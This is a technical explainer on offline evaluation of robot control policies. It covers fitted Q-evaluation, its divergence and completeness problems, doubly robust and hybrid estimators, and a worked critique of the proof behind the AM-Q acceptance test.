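The bound would give a certificate if the operator could measure the mean squared Bellman error on the log. But T^π f is an average over all possible next states, and the log usually contains only one next state for each state and action. If the operator replaces T^π f with the single logged target r + γf(s′, π), the average squared difference between f(s, a) and that target equals the mean squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target, and that variance depends on f.

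Suppose a grasp is firm half the time and loose half the time. A firm grasp always ends in success and a loose one in failure, and there is no discounting. The table compares the true Q-function with a false one.

| | True Q-function | False alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the grasp | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with a firm grip | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value with a loose grip | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared difference from logged targets | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
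| Mean squared Bellman error | 0 | 0.031 |

The false function has half the loss of the true one, even with unlimited data, because it understates how much the outcome of a grasp matters. In ordinary regression, the noise in the targets is the same for every function, so it doesn't affect which function has the smallest loss.

If the analyst had two independent next states for the same state and action, they could multiply the two differences, and the noise would average out. This method, called double sampling, requires a simulator or an environment that can be reset exactly. The alternative is to estimate the noise with a second regression and subtract it. Jiang and Xie point out that this works only if the second regression's function class contains T^π f for every f under consideration. Without double sampling, then, the analyst can measure the Bellman error only by making another assumption,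 which they can't confirm from the log.

FQE avoids the problem during fitting by holding the targets fixed within each regression. But that creates a different problem.

### Divergence with the true Q-function in the class

Realizability, the assumption that F contains Q^π, does not guarantee that FQE converges. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy that FQE can diverge even with infinite data, exact regression and a function class with a single parameter.

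For example, suppose an arm has two positions, near and far, and two commands. From either position, "forward" puts the arm in the far position and "back" puts it in the near one. Every reward is 0, so the true Q-function is 0 everywhere. The old controller picks each command by tossing a fair coin, so each of the four combinations of position and command makes up a quarter of the log. The new controller always picks "forward".

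Let F contain the functions wφ, where φ is 1 for forward at near, 2 for forward at far and 0 for back. Setting w = 0 gives the true Q-function. Since going forward always leads to the far position, both forward commands have the target 0.99 × 2w_k = 1.98w_k. The back command doesn't affect the fit, because its prediction is always 0. The regression therefore minimises

(w − 1.98w_k)² + (2w − 1.98w_k)²,

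and the solution is w_{k+1} = 1.188w_k. Starting from w = 1, the estimated return after 50 iterations is about 5,500, though the true return is 0. Poor coverage isn't to blame, since C is below 4.

This happens because the Bellman update and the regression use different measures of distance. An exact Bellman update always shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. In the example, one update of φ reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.98. But the regression uses the mean square over the logged data, and the same update raises that from 1.25 to 2.45. Least squares then finds the nearest function in F, but this isn't enough to undo the increase.

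### Bellman completeness

The usual fix is to assume Bellman completeness, meaning that T^π f belongs to F for every f in F. With enough data, each regression then returns T^π Q_{k−1} exactly, so FQE becomes exact Bellman iteration and its largest error shrinks by a factor of γ with each iteration. In the example, a table with a separate value for each of the four combinations is complete.

Some environments guarantee completeness for a suitable class. Jiang and Xie give the example of rewards and transition probabilities that are both linear in known features, which makes every Bellman update linear too. There is no such guarantee for a neural network and a real gripper.

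A larger function class can violate completeness even when a smaller one satisfies it. In the two-position example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, because updating zero gives zero. Adding the functions wφ breaks completeness and makes FQE diverge, and expanding the class to the full table restores completeness. This happens because the class must also contain the Bellman update of every function added to it. Ordinary regression has no such requirement, so a richer class can only bring the best available fit closer to the truth. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the completeness assumption undesirable because a rich class may violate it severely.

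Le and colleagues measure the violation by the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance between any T^π f and its nearest function in F. Their bound on FQE's error in the return has one term that shrinks with more data, one that shrinks with more iterations, and one proportional to the inherent Bellman error. At γ = 0.99, with an inherent Bellman error of 0.001, the bound allows an error of about 2 points in the return even with perfect coverage. This error is evaluation bias, so a confidence interval from refitting on resampled logs doesn't reveal it.

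They also say that nobody can estimate the inherent error in general, and they assume that a sufficiently expressive class makes it small. A class that can approximate almost any function does make it small but needs far more data, and classes of intermediate expressiveness can be worse than the one the analyst started with.

Even exact completeness leaves a demanding bound. For a close relative of FQE that minimises the Bellman error directly, Jiang and Xie show that n independent transitions give an error in the return of at most the order of

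V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C ln(|F|/δ) / n ),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class and V_max the largest possible return. Take γ = 0.99, C = 4, δ = 0.05 and a class of only 1,100 functions. Ignoring the constant factor, an error of 3 points out of 100 requires about 440 million transitions, more than a year of continuous logging at ten steps a second. As with the bounds for transition models, this is a worst-case figure.

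### Reweighting the regression

*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025; revised 2026) changes how the regression measures distance. It multiplies each squared difference by a weight w_β(s, a), so that the regression puts most emphasis on the states and actions the candidate policy would visit. The function class and the targets stay the same.

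To define the weights, draw a state from the log, follow the candidate from there, and stop after each step with probability 1 − β. Let d_β be the resulting distribution of states and actions, and let w_β be its ratio to the log's distribution. If we draw a pair from d_β and take one more step under the candidate, no pair becomes more than 1/β times as likely as it is under d_β, because d_β already includes those continuations with weight β. Averaging an error over the next step can therefore raise its root mean square by a factor of at most 1/√β. The Bellman update also multiplies the error by γ, so the overall factor is

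γ/√β.

This factor is below 1 for any β between γ² and 1. If the function class is convex, replacing two functions with their nearest members of the class, by the same measure, never increases the distance between them, so FQE converges without completeness. The natural choice β = γ gives a factor of √γ, or 0.995 at γ = 0.99. In the two-position example, the far position then gets 99.5% of the weight on forward commands, and w shrinks by about 0.9% per iteration instead of growing by 18.8%.

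If F doesn't contain Q^π, the limit can be off by up to 1/(1 − γ/√β) times the error of the best approximation in F, a factor of about 200 in this case. The estimated return can be much more accurate. Suppose the runs that define d_β begin from the real starting distribution, β equals γ, the weights are exact, and adding a constant to any function in F gives another function in F. The regression then makes the average Bellman error under the candidate's occupancy zero, so by the identity above, the estimated return is exact even though the Q-function is wrong.

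In practice the analyst has to estimate the weights. They satisfy a balance condition for every function g,

E_D[ w_β(s, a) g(s, a) ] = (1 − β) E_D[ g(s, π) ] + β E_D[ w_β(s, a) g(s′, π) ],

which involves logged states and actions but no rewards. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026), by the same two researchers, solves for the weights with another series of fitted updates. That method also converges without a completeness condition, but it needs a class that contains the true ratio. So the operator replaces completeness with a second realizability assumption, and still needs coverage. Mistakes in the weights do the most damage where Bellman updates fall far outside F.

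Van der Laan and Kallus tested weighted FQE with exact weights on two small problems: a classic seven-state example of divergence, and random 100-state environments with a linear class that contained Q^π but wasn't complete. Weighted FQE stayed stable in both, while ordinary FQE converged slowly or diverged. They also tested estimated weights on a cart-pole balancing task with 25,000 transitions per dataset. Weighting reduced the mean error in the estimated return from 6.00 to 5.15 and improved accuracy on 44 of 50 datasets. The gain was consistent but modest, and the two policies in this task were quite similar. The theory also requires a convex function class, which excludes standard neural networks.

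### Actions outside the log

Every FQE target uses the value of an action the candidate would take, and the old controller may never have tried that action. If the log contains only light grips and the candidate grips hard, a function can fit every logged transition well and still be wrong about hard grips. The next round of targets then includes that error.

*Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (Lin, Miao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the error at unlogged actions when each action is a whole curve, such as a complete arm movement. Its results are for fitted Q-iteration, but FQE also evaluates its fitted functions at unlogged actions. Without further conditions, a small average error on the logged actions implies nothing about the error at the policy's own actions. Even under the paper's conditions, the error at the policy's actions may exceed any fixed multiple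 of the average error on the logged actions.

In one example, every action the policies can choose lies at a positive distance from every logged action. The error at the policy's actions shrinks only as the 8/9 power of the error on the log, so the ratio of the first error to the second grows without limit as the fit improves. The error at the policy's actions still goes to zero along with the error on the log, because the policy's movements are smooth and the log contains enough variation in the directions that matter. An operator relying on this has to argue for both the smoothness and the variation, since a low regression loss doesn't establish either.

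### Hierarchical controllers and time limits

FQE also assumes that the candidate chooses its action from the current state alone. Many robot controllers instead pick a skill, such as "push" or "lift", and stick with it for several steps. FQE can still be run by averaging over the skills in each state, but this evaluates a controller that picks a new skill at every step. Deng and Hanna (2026), in *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation*, prove that the error then converges to the difference between the two controllers' returns, regardless of the amount of data or the richness of the function class. They solve this by treating the active skill as part of the state. The log needn't record any skills, because each logged transition can provide a target for every skill the candidate might be using.

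Time limits cause another error, truncation bias. A robot often earns a reward only on success, and the operator stops each episode after a few hundred steps. If the analyst treats a time-out as a real ending, the target at the last step is 0, as if the robot could never have succeeded.

Suppose a controller keeps retrying a grasp and succeeds with probability 2% at each step. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, its return is 0.67. If every logged episode is cut off at 50 steps and FQE treats the cut-offs as failures, the estimate converges to 0.49. This bias can also make a new controller look better than the old one when it isn't. If the old controller recovers slowly from mistakes and the new one either succeeds quickly or fails for good, the time limit lowers the old one's estimate more.

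If the operator only cares about success within the time limit, a time-out is a failure, and the Q-function needs the remaining time as an input. Otherwise the log should mark which episodes timed out, so that the target after a time-out can use the estimated value of the last state. That estimate is reliable only if other episodes continued from similar states.

In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) look for such similar states automatically. They evaluate the policy that collected the data, not a new one. Their method first learns from successful episodes how many steps remain until the goal, then uses those values to correct the timed-out episodes. In two simulated tasks and one with a real robot folding cloth, it was the best of five methods at recognising when success was within reach. On cloth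 folding it scored more than twice as high as the runner-up, a version of the same method without the correction. But it was somewhat worse at recognising failed episodes, because the network can't distinguish some of them from successful ones. Those mistakes inflate the estimated value, which is more dangerous than underestimating it when deciding whether to approve a candidate policy.

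## How can a learned model and a fitted Q-function be combined?

A learned transition model adds some error at every simulated step. A fitted Q-function estimates the total future return without simulating each step, but any bias left by the regression also biases that estimate. There are several ways to combine the two, and they reduce different errors.

### Short rollouts with a Q-value at the end

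One option is to simulate the candidate policy for H steps and let the fitted Q-function stand in for all later rewards:

Ĵ_H = E_model[ Σ_{t<H} γᵗ r(s_t, a_t) + γᴴ Q̂(s_H, a_H) ].

One way to combine them is to simulate the policy for H steps in the learned model, then use the fitted Q-function to estimate the return from there on. Setting H = 0 gives the FQE estimate, and as H grows without limit, the estimate comes from simulation alone. *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Feinberg, Wan and colleagues, 2018) proposed this method to speed up learning for agents that can still collect new data.

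Adding a Q-value at the end of a simulated rollout also accounts for rewards after the cut-off, so the rollout doesn't have to match the length of a full episode. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mention the option of stopping rollouts at the typical length of a logged episode. That length could be wrong for a better treatment policy, which might keep patients alive longer or discharge them sooner.

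Let e_t be the size of the model's average error, at simulated step t, in predicting the candidate's true value at the next state. Let ε_Q be the largest error of Q̂ at the states where the rollouts end. Telescoping over H steps gives

|Ĵ_H − J(π)| ≤ Σ_{t<H} γᵗ⁺¹ e_t + γᴴ ε_Q.

Suppose γ = 0.99, returns range from 0 to 100, and the Q-function is off by 10 points. The model's error is 0.001 points at the first step and grows by 0.001 at each later step, as the simulated arm drifts away from the logged data.

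| Simulated steps H | Model's share of the bound | Q-function's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 9.04 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 6.05 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 2.65 | 3.66 | 6.3 |
| 200 | 5.92 | 1.34 | 7.3 |
| No limit | 9.90 | 0 | 9.9 |

Adding one more step to the rollout lowers the bound as long as e_H is below (1 − γ)ε_Q/γ, which is about 0.1 points here. If the model's error were the same at every step, the best choice would be either H = 0 or no limit. An intermediate length helps only when the model is more accurate early in the rollout than later.

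An operator can't fill in such a table from the log, because e_t depends on the real transition probabilities and the candidate's true values. The Q-function's error may also grow with H. Feinberg and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems, the mean squared error after H steps of simulation is about γ²ᴴ times the Q-function's mean squared error at the states reached, plus a term for the model's error. A Q-function trained only on logged states is often less accurate at those simulated states, and in their experiments this cancelled the benefit of simulating even with a perfect model. Their remedy was to train the Q-function on simulated states as well.

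*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also found limited gains in online learning, where the algorithms needed about as much data with a perfect model as with a learned one. Those experiments measured how fast policies improved, so they don't directly show how accurate the estimated returns were. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (2018) adjusts the rollout length H during learning because no fixed length suits every state.

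For long robot tasks, the best number of simulated steps, H, may be zero. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applied FQE to policies that act on camera images. On the longest tasks, FQE's return error was 5.63%, compared with 54.4% for the best evaluator that simulated the policy in a video model. If a Q-function is off by 5.63 points out of 100 and γ is 0.99, a simulated step helps only if the error it introduces in the next state's value is less than about 0.06 points.

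### Adding up the old policy's advantages

The operator needs the difference between two returns and can estimate it directly. This approach is based on the performance difference lemma, an identity that Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*.

Run the candidate in the real environment, but score each state by V^b, its value under the old policy. Over a whole trajectory,

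Σ_t γᵗ [ r_t + γV^b(s_{t+1}) − V^b(s_t) ] = Σ_t γᵗ r_t − V^b(s_0),

because every other value term cancels. For a given state and action, r_t + γV^b(s_{t+1}) averages to Q^b(s_t, a_t), so the bracket averages to the advantage A^b(s_t, a_t). Both policies start from the same distribution, so V^b(s_0) averages to J(π_b). Therefore

J(π) − J(π_b) = E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ A^b(s_t, a_t) ].

We can check this with the grasping example. Once the arm holds a part, moving it slowly is worth 0.9 and moving it fast is worth 0.6. The old controller does each half the time, so it averages 0.75, and the new controller's slow move has an advantage of 0.15. The new controller makes that move in 80% of runs, one step into the run, so we multiply the advantage by 0.8 and by the discount factor of 0.9. This gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.108, which is the difference between the two returns, 0.648 and 0.54.

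*Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives the fixed-horizon version of the lemma, in which the advantages also depend on the time step. An operator with a time limit per attempt needs this version.

We can turn the identity into an estimate by fitting Q̂^b to the log, computing Â^b(s, a) = Q̂^b(s, a) − Q̂^b(s, π_b), and averaging the discounted sum of Â^b over the candidate's rollouts in the learned model. If the model and the Q-function are both exact, this average equals the improvement. The AM-Q test used in robot learning also sums a fitted Q-function along simulated rollouts.

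Q^b is easier to fit than Q^π. The log records the old policy's next actions, so the regression needs no values for untried actions. The same Q̂^b can also be reused for every candidate policy. However, it must be accurate for each candidate's actions, and computing the advantage requires the old policy's action probabilities or a separate estimate of V^b.

When neither part is exact, applying the telescoping argument again gives the error in the estimated improvement:

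Δ̂ − Δ = E[ (Â^b − A^b)(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ) · E[ ((P̂ − P)(V^π − V^b))(s, a) ],

where (s, a) comes from the candidate's occupancy in the model. In the second term, the model's mistakes multiply only the difference between the two policies' values. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the model's L1 error is at most 0.01. The simulation lemma then allows an error of 49.5 points in the candidate's return. If the new policy is between 0 and 10 points better than the old one in every state, the second term is at most 4.95. The first term is less forgiving, because an advantage that is 0.05 points too high on average adds 5 points to the estimate.

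The method can also catch a mistake that simulation misses. The controller whose rare opening command makes it drop the part earns 1, but the model predicts 100. Suppose the old controller earns 80 from any state in which it holds a part. Simulation alone then estimates an improvement of 100 − 80 = +20. But the log contains a few real uses of the command, and if Q̂^b has learned from them, the command's advantage is 1 − 80 = −79. The later simulated steps wrongly add about 20, for a total of about −59. The true improvement is −79, so the estimate is about 20 too high, but it is still negative and the method correctly rejects the controller.

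This works only if Q̂^b comes from real transitions. If the analyst computes it inside the same learned model, the identity holds within that model, so the sum equals the difference between the two simulated returns, which is again +20.

Averaging the advantages over the logged states would require no model, but those states are distributed differently from the ones the new policy would visit, a problem Kakade and Langford call "measure mismatch".

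### Correcting the Q-function with logged rewards

Doubly robust estimation starts from a fitted or model-derived Q-function and uses the log to correct it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it from single decisions to sequences. Let V̂(s) be the average of Q̂(s, a) over the candidate's actions, and let w_t be the product of the ratios π/π_b for all actions up to and including step t. The estimate is the average over logged trajectories of

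V̂(s_0) + Σ_t γᵗ w_t [ r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ].

The first term is the usual Q-function estimate, which is too high by the total Bellman error along the candidate's trajectories. The bracket is a single noisy measurement of that error with its sign reversed, and the weights shift the average from the old policy's behaviour to the candidate's. The formula never squares the bracket, so the noise averages out and the double-sampling problem doesn't arise.

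The estimate is unbiased, even if Q̂ is inaccurate, when the old policy's action probabilities are known, the old policy has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take, and Q̂ was fitted on separate data. However, the estimate can have high variance. Jiang and Li show that an accurate Q̂ removes the variance due to the old policy's choice of actions, but not the variance due to random rewards and transitions.

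That remainder can be large. Suppose each step in the earlier 20-step coin-tossing example pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. Even with a perfect Q-function and a thousand logged runs, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 23, although returns can only range from 0 to 20.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation*, avoid the product of ratios by weighting by occupancy. In terms of states and actions, let w(s, a) be the candidate's occupancy divided by the log's distribution and ŵ an estimate of it. The estimate becomes

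Ĵ = E[ V̂(s_0) ] + E_D[ ŵ(s, a) ( r + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a) ) ] / (1 − γ).

With unlimited data, the first term is wrong by E_D[ w (Q̂ − T^πQ̂) ] / (1 − γ), and the correction subtracts the same expression with ŵ in place of w. What remains is

Ĵ − J(π) = E_D[ (w − ŵ)(s, a) · (Q̂ − T^πQ̂)(s, a) ] / (1 − γ).

The bias is an average of the product of two errors, so it vanishes if either the weights or the Q-function is exactly right.

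When both are wrong, the result depends on how their errors combine. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the new controller spends half its discounted time over the bin, earning 0.6 per step, and half carrying parts, earning 1 per step, so its return is 80. The estimated weights assign 60% of the time to being over the bin and 40% to carrying.

| Bellman error of the Q-function | Error using Q̂ alone | Error using weights alone | Error of the combination |
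|---|---|---|---|
| 0 over the bin, +0.1 while carrying | +5 | −4 | +1 |
| −0.1 over the bin, +0.1 while carrying | 0 | −4 | +2 |

In the first row, the combination is more accurate than either of its parts. In the second, the Q-function's errors happen to cancel, so the imperfect correction makes the estimate worse. The operator can't tell which row applies, because the log alone isn't enough to determine the true weights or, without further assumptions, the Bellman error.

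A certificate needs a bound on the estimator's bias, which is at most the root-mean-square error of the weights times the root-mean-square Bellman error of the fitted Q-function, divided by 1 − γ. With errors of 0.5 and 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2.5 points. Confidence intervals based on this estimator usually rely on the bias shrinking faster than sampling noise, which happens if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Errors in the weights enter the occupancy-weighted regression of van der Laan and Kallus through a similar product.

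The trajectory version needs the old policy's action probabilities. Deng and colleagues point out that robot logs rarely record these and often mix data from human operators, scripted controllers and earlier policies. The probabilities can be estimated, but *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods and found that poor estimates of the old policy made doubly robust methods worse than simple ones such as FQE. Doubly robust methods did best when the model or function class was badly wrong.

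### Blending simulation and importance weighting

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, first reduce the estimate's variance by dividing the importance weights at each step by their sum over all trajectories. This biases the estimate towards the old policy's return. With a single trajectory, it is just an unbiased estimate of that return. In certification with a small dataset, a bad candidate can therefore look nearly as good as the baseline.

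They then split each trajectory in time. Their j-step estimate uses weighted logged rewards up to step j and the model's predictions afterwards. A small j gives low variance but more of the model's bias, and a large j does the opposite. Their method, MAGIC, averages estimates for several values of j, with nonnegative weights x_j that sum to one and minimise

(Σ_j x_j b̂_j)² + Σ_{i,j} x_i x_j Ω̂_ij,

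where b̂_j is the estimated bias of the j-step estimate and Ω̂ the estimated covariance matrix. The sum is an estimate of the mean squared error.

In one test problem, the model converged to the wrong environment and its error levelled off, while the error of the weighted doubly robust estimate kept falling. In another, the model was correct and more accurate than the weighted doubly robust estimate. MAGIC came close to the better method in both problems. In a third problem, the state lacked important information only early in each trajectory, and MAGIC was more accurate than either method because it relied on logged data early and on the model later.

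The bias is hard to estimate because it depends on the return the analyst wants to know. MAGIC estimates it as the distance from each j-step estimate to a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate. With little data the interval is wide, so a biased model's estimate can fall inside it and be assigned zero bias. Thomas and Brunskill accept this because variance usually dominates the error in small samples. That makes sense for minimising average error, but a certificate has to hold in small samples too.

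In *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022) use the same split but keep the importance weights between 0.9 and 1.1. This limits the variance, but the logged rewards then partly reflect the old policy's actions. Without any weights, if the two policies' action probabilities differ by 0.1 on average (in total variation, half the L1 distance), ten logged steps at γ = 0.99 add about 5.2 points to their error bound, while the total reward from those steps is at most 9.6 points. They choose the number of logged steps by minimising an approximation of the bound, and their method outperformed the other estimators they tested on simulated control tasks.

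### Fitting the Q-function to simulated transitions

It is also possible to run FQE on data from the model. For a chosen set of states and actions, each iteration solves

Q_k = argmin_{f∈F} Σ_{(s,a)} ( f(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ E_{s′∼P̂(·|s,a)}[ Q_{k−1}(s′, π) ] )².

An analyst who fits the Q-function to transitions simulated from the learned model can draw as many next states as needed from the same state and action, which solves the double-sampling problem within the model. The analyst can also sample the candidate policy's own actions and choose states in proportion to how often the candidate visits them in the model, which helps keep the regression stable.

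But the procedure estimates the Q-function of the model, not of the real environment. If T̂^π is the Bellman operator of the model and V_f(s) the average of f over the candidate's actions, the error of the fitted function f in the real return is

Ĵ − J(π) = E[ (f − T̂^π f)(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ) · E[ ((P̂ − P)V_f)(s, a) ],

with (s, a) from the real occupancy d^π. More simulation and a better fit can remove the first term but leave the second untouched. For the gripper that loses its part once in 200 steps in reality but never in the model, FQE on simulated data can reach a loss of zero and still give a return of 100 instead of 66.9.

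Mixing in real transitions helps where they exist. If half the transitions in the gripper example are real, the regression behaves as if the part fell once in 400 steps, and the estimate drops to about 80. Where the log has no data, the estimate still depends on the simulated transitions. *Q-Learning With World Models* (Dong, Jia et al., 2026) avoids this bias by training the policy and the Q-function only on real transitions and using the model to search for good actions. Its setting is online, so the robot keeps collecting new data.

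### When the model and FQE are the same calculation

An operator might run FQE and a simulation separately and take comfort if they agree. In the linear case, that agreement is guaranteed. Suppose Q̂(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ for a vector of known features φ, and let φ^π(s′) be the average features of the candidate's actions in s′. With S = Σ_n φ_nφ_nᵀ, summed over the logged transitions, least squares gives

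θ_k = R̂ + γM̂θ_{k−1}, where R̂ = S⁻¹ Σ_n φ_n r_n and M̂ = S⁻¹ Σ_n φ_n φ^π(s′_n)ᵀ.

Here R̂ is also the least-squares prediction of the reward, and M̂ is the least-squares prediction of the next features. Evaluating the candidate in that linear model means iterating the same equation. Duan and Wang proved this equivalence, and it also holds when both regressions use the same ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients.

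The two methods can therefore make the same error. In the two-position example where FQE diverges, the feature is never larger than 2. The fitted linear model multiplies the feature by 1.2 at every step, so after one step from the far position it predicts a feature of 2.4, which no real state has. After 50 iterations, both methods estimate the return at about 5,500, although every reward is zero.

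Adding importance weights doesn't necessarily provide an independent check either. Duan and Wang show that the linear FQE estimate is also a weighted average of the logged rewards, with weights that are linear in the same features. If the regression has converged and has no ridge penalty, its residuals sum to zero when multiplied by any such weights, so a doubly robust correction that uses these weights doesn't change the estimate.

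Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and simulation in a learned model are exactly equivalent only when both use linear functions with the same features, data and penalties. Neural networks can give different answers, but two networks trained on the same log both lack any data or variables missing from it. Disagreement between the two estimates is therefore more informative than agreement. If FQE gives 88 and simulation gives 80, at least one is off by 4 points or more.

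## Does the AM-Q test guarantee that an accepted policy is better?

AM-Q tests whether a change to a robot's controller, or policy, is an improvement, without running the robot. It runs the changed policy in a learned transition model and adds up a fitted Q-function along the simulated steps. Lei, He and colleagues (2023) introduced AM-Q in *Uni-O4* as part of a training algorithm and argued that it guarantees improvement each time the algorithm accepts a new policy.

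The AM-Q test does not guarantee that an accepted policy is better. Its proof contains an algebraic mistake, and its score can rank the worse of two policies higher even when the model and the Q-function are both perfect. The test has still worked reasonably well in two robot-learning systems. Its published accuracy comes from simulated running and hopping tasks, where the flaw in the score probably has little effect.

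### Why Uni-O4 needed an offline test

The simplest way to improve a policy from a log is to improve it only once. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) describes a one-step method that fits the behaviour policy's Q-function and then trains a new policy to give more probability to actions with high values. A second round of improvement would need the new policy's Q-function, and the log contains no data from that policy.

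Stopping after one round keeps the new policy close to the old one. Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization (BPPO), which Zifeng Zhuang and colleagues published in 2023, runs for many rounds. It takes its objective from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for online learning. Each update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The objective stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has changed by more than a set fraction (25% in Uni-O4). After some updates, the new policy becomes the starting point for the next round.

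BPPO bounds how much a single round can go wrong, but the errors add up over rounds. Lei and colleagues explain that BPPO therefore ran policies in the real environment to check for improvement before each replacement. The operator of a robot arm needs to avoid such trials.

Uni-O4 keeps BPPO's objective and uses AM-Q in place of the real trial. It trains four policies in parallel, each starting from a different imitation of the logged behaviour, for 10,000 gradient steps each. Every 100 steps it decides for each policy whether the updated version should replace the current one, which makes about 400 decisions from a single log.

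### The score and the acceptance rule

The AM-Q score of a policy π is

S(π) = E[ Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} Q̂(s_t, a_t) ],

where the actions come from π and the states from H-step rollouts in the learned model P̂. Uni-O4 replaces the current policy π_k with the update π if

S(π) − S(π_k) > 0.

AM-Q adds up Q-values where ordinary simulation adds up rewards.

Lei and colleagues describe AM-Q as a combination of an approximate model and fitted Q-evaluation, but its Q̂ comes from implicit Q-learning (IQL) and is not the Q-function of the policy under test. IQL fits two functions to the log. One regression fits Q̂(s, a) to the target r + γV̂(s′). The other fits V̂(s) to the Q-values of the actions logged in state s, weighting each squared error by τ if the Q-value lies above V̂ and by 1 − τ if it lies below. A τ above 0.5 therefore pushes V̂ above the average of those Q-values.

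In the earlier grasping example, the log contained equal numbers of slow moves, worth 0.9, and fast moves, worth 0.6. V̂ would be 0.75 with τ = 0.5, 0.81 with τ = 0.7 and 0.87 with τ = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V̂ approaches 0.9, the value of the best logged action.

Because of this limit, Lei and colleagues treat Q̂ as an approximation of Q\*, the Q-function of the best possible policy. In their experiments, however, τ is 0.7 for most tasks, 0.9 for a set of maze tasks, and 0.5 for two datasets. At 0.5, Q̂ estimates the behaviour policy's Q-function.

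All candidates share the same Q̂, so testing a new one takes little compute. It needs new rollouts but no new regression. Sharing Q̂ also avoids the FQE problem of building regression targets from actions that the log doesn't contain. When Lei and colleagues refitted the Q-function to each new policy, more refitting steps produced worse policies, which they attribute to overestimated values. But a shared Q̂ doesn't measure how well a particular candidate will continue after its next action, because Q\* is the value of an action if the best possible policy takes over afterwards.

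### The mistake in the proof

The published theorem limits how far the score in the model can be from the score the same policy would get in the real environment:

|S_P(π) − S_P̂(π)| ≤ Q_max · H(H − 1)/2 · √( 2 KL(Pπρ ‖ P̂πρ) ).

Here Q_max is the largest absolute value of Q̂, ρ is the starting distribution, and Pπρ is the distribution of the state after one real step under π. The model's accuracy enters only through its prediction of that first step, although rollouts can last 1,000 steps.

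To see how this happens, let A be the operation that moves the distribution of states and actions forward by one real step, and B the same operation in the model. If d_0 is the distribution at the start, the two distributions after t steps are Aᵗd_0 and Bᵗd_0. The proof factors their difference as

Aᵗ − Bᵗ = (Aᵗ⁻¹ + Aᵗ⁻²B + … + Bᵗ⁻¹)(A − B).

This equation is correct for numbers but not for operations whose order matters. For t = 2, the right-hand side expands to A² − AB + BA − B². The middle terms cancel only if a simulated step followed by a real one always gives the same result as the reverse order. In the faulty version, A − B always acts on d_0, so only the first step's error counts.

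A case with H = 3 shows that the theorem itself is false. An arm starts above a part, closes its gripper at the first step and lifts at the second. In reality, the part always slips out during the lift, but the model predicts that the gripper holds it. Let Q̂ be 1 when the arm holds a part in the air and 0 in all other states. These values can be correct, because this grip never succeeds in reality. The real score is 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, and the simulated score is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The model predicts the first step perfectly, so the KL divergence is 0 and the theorem implies that the two scores are equal. In fact, the simulated score is too high by 1, which is the dangerous direction.

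The correct factorisation is

Aᵗ − Bᵗ = Σ_{j=0}^{t−1} Aᵗ⁻¹⁻ʲ (A − B) Bʲ,

in which A − B acts on the distribution that the model reaches after j steps. Let ε_j be the L1 distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions at that point. Neither A nor B can increase an L1 distance, so adding up the differences over the rollout gives

|S_P(π) − S_P̂(π)| ≤ Q_max · Σ_{j=0}^{H−2} (H − 1 − j) ε_j.

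An error at step j affects every later term of the score, so the bound counts it H − 1 − j times. In the slipping example, ε_0 is 0 and ε_1 is 2, so the bound is 2, which covers the gap of 1.

At the ICLR conference the following year, Lei, He and colleagues (2024) published the same theorem with the same proof.

### What the corrected bound permits

If the model's error is at most ε at every step of the rollout, the corrected bound is Q_max · ε · H(H − 1)/2, which is related to the simulation lemma. The formula looks like the published one, but ε now has to cover every step. With H = 50, Q_max = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 61, while the largest possible score is 50. If the Q-values are known to lie between 0 and 1, subtracting the midpoint halves the bound to about 31, which is still more than half the largest possible score.

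The rollout lengths in Uni-O4 range from 4 to 1,000 steps, so the bound's usefulness varies enormously.

| Tasks in Uni-O4 | Rollout length H | Corrected bound (ε = 0.05, Q_max = 1) | Largest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated kitchen | 4 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Four-legged robot | 20 | 9.5 | 20 |
| Simulated ant maze | 150 | 559 | 150 |
| Simulated locomotion | 1,000 | 24,975 | 1,000 |

For the locomotion tasks, limiting the error to 1% of the largest possible score would require an ε of 0.00002. *ADM-v2* presents a model designed for full-length rollouts and reports that other models become less accurate over rollouts that long as errors accumulate.

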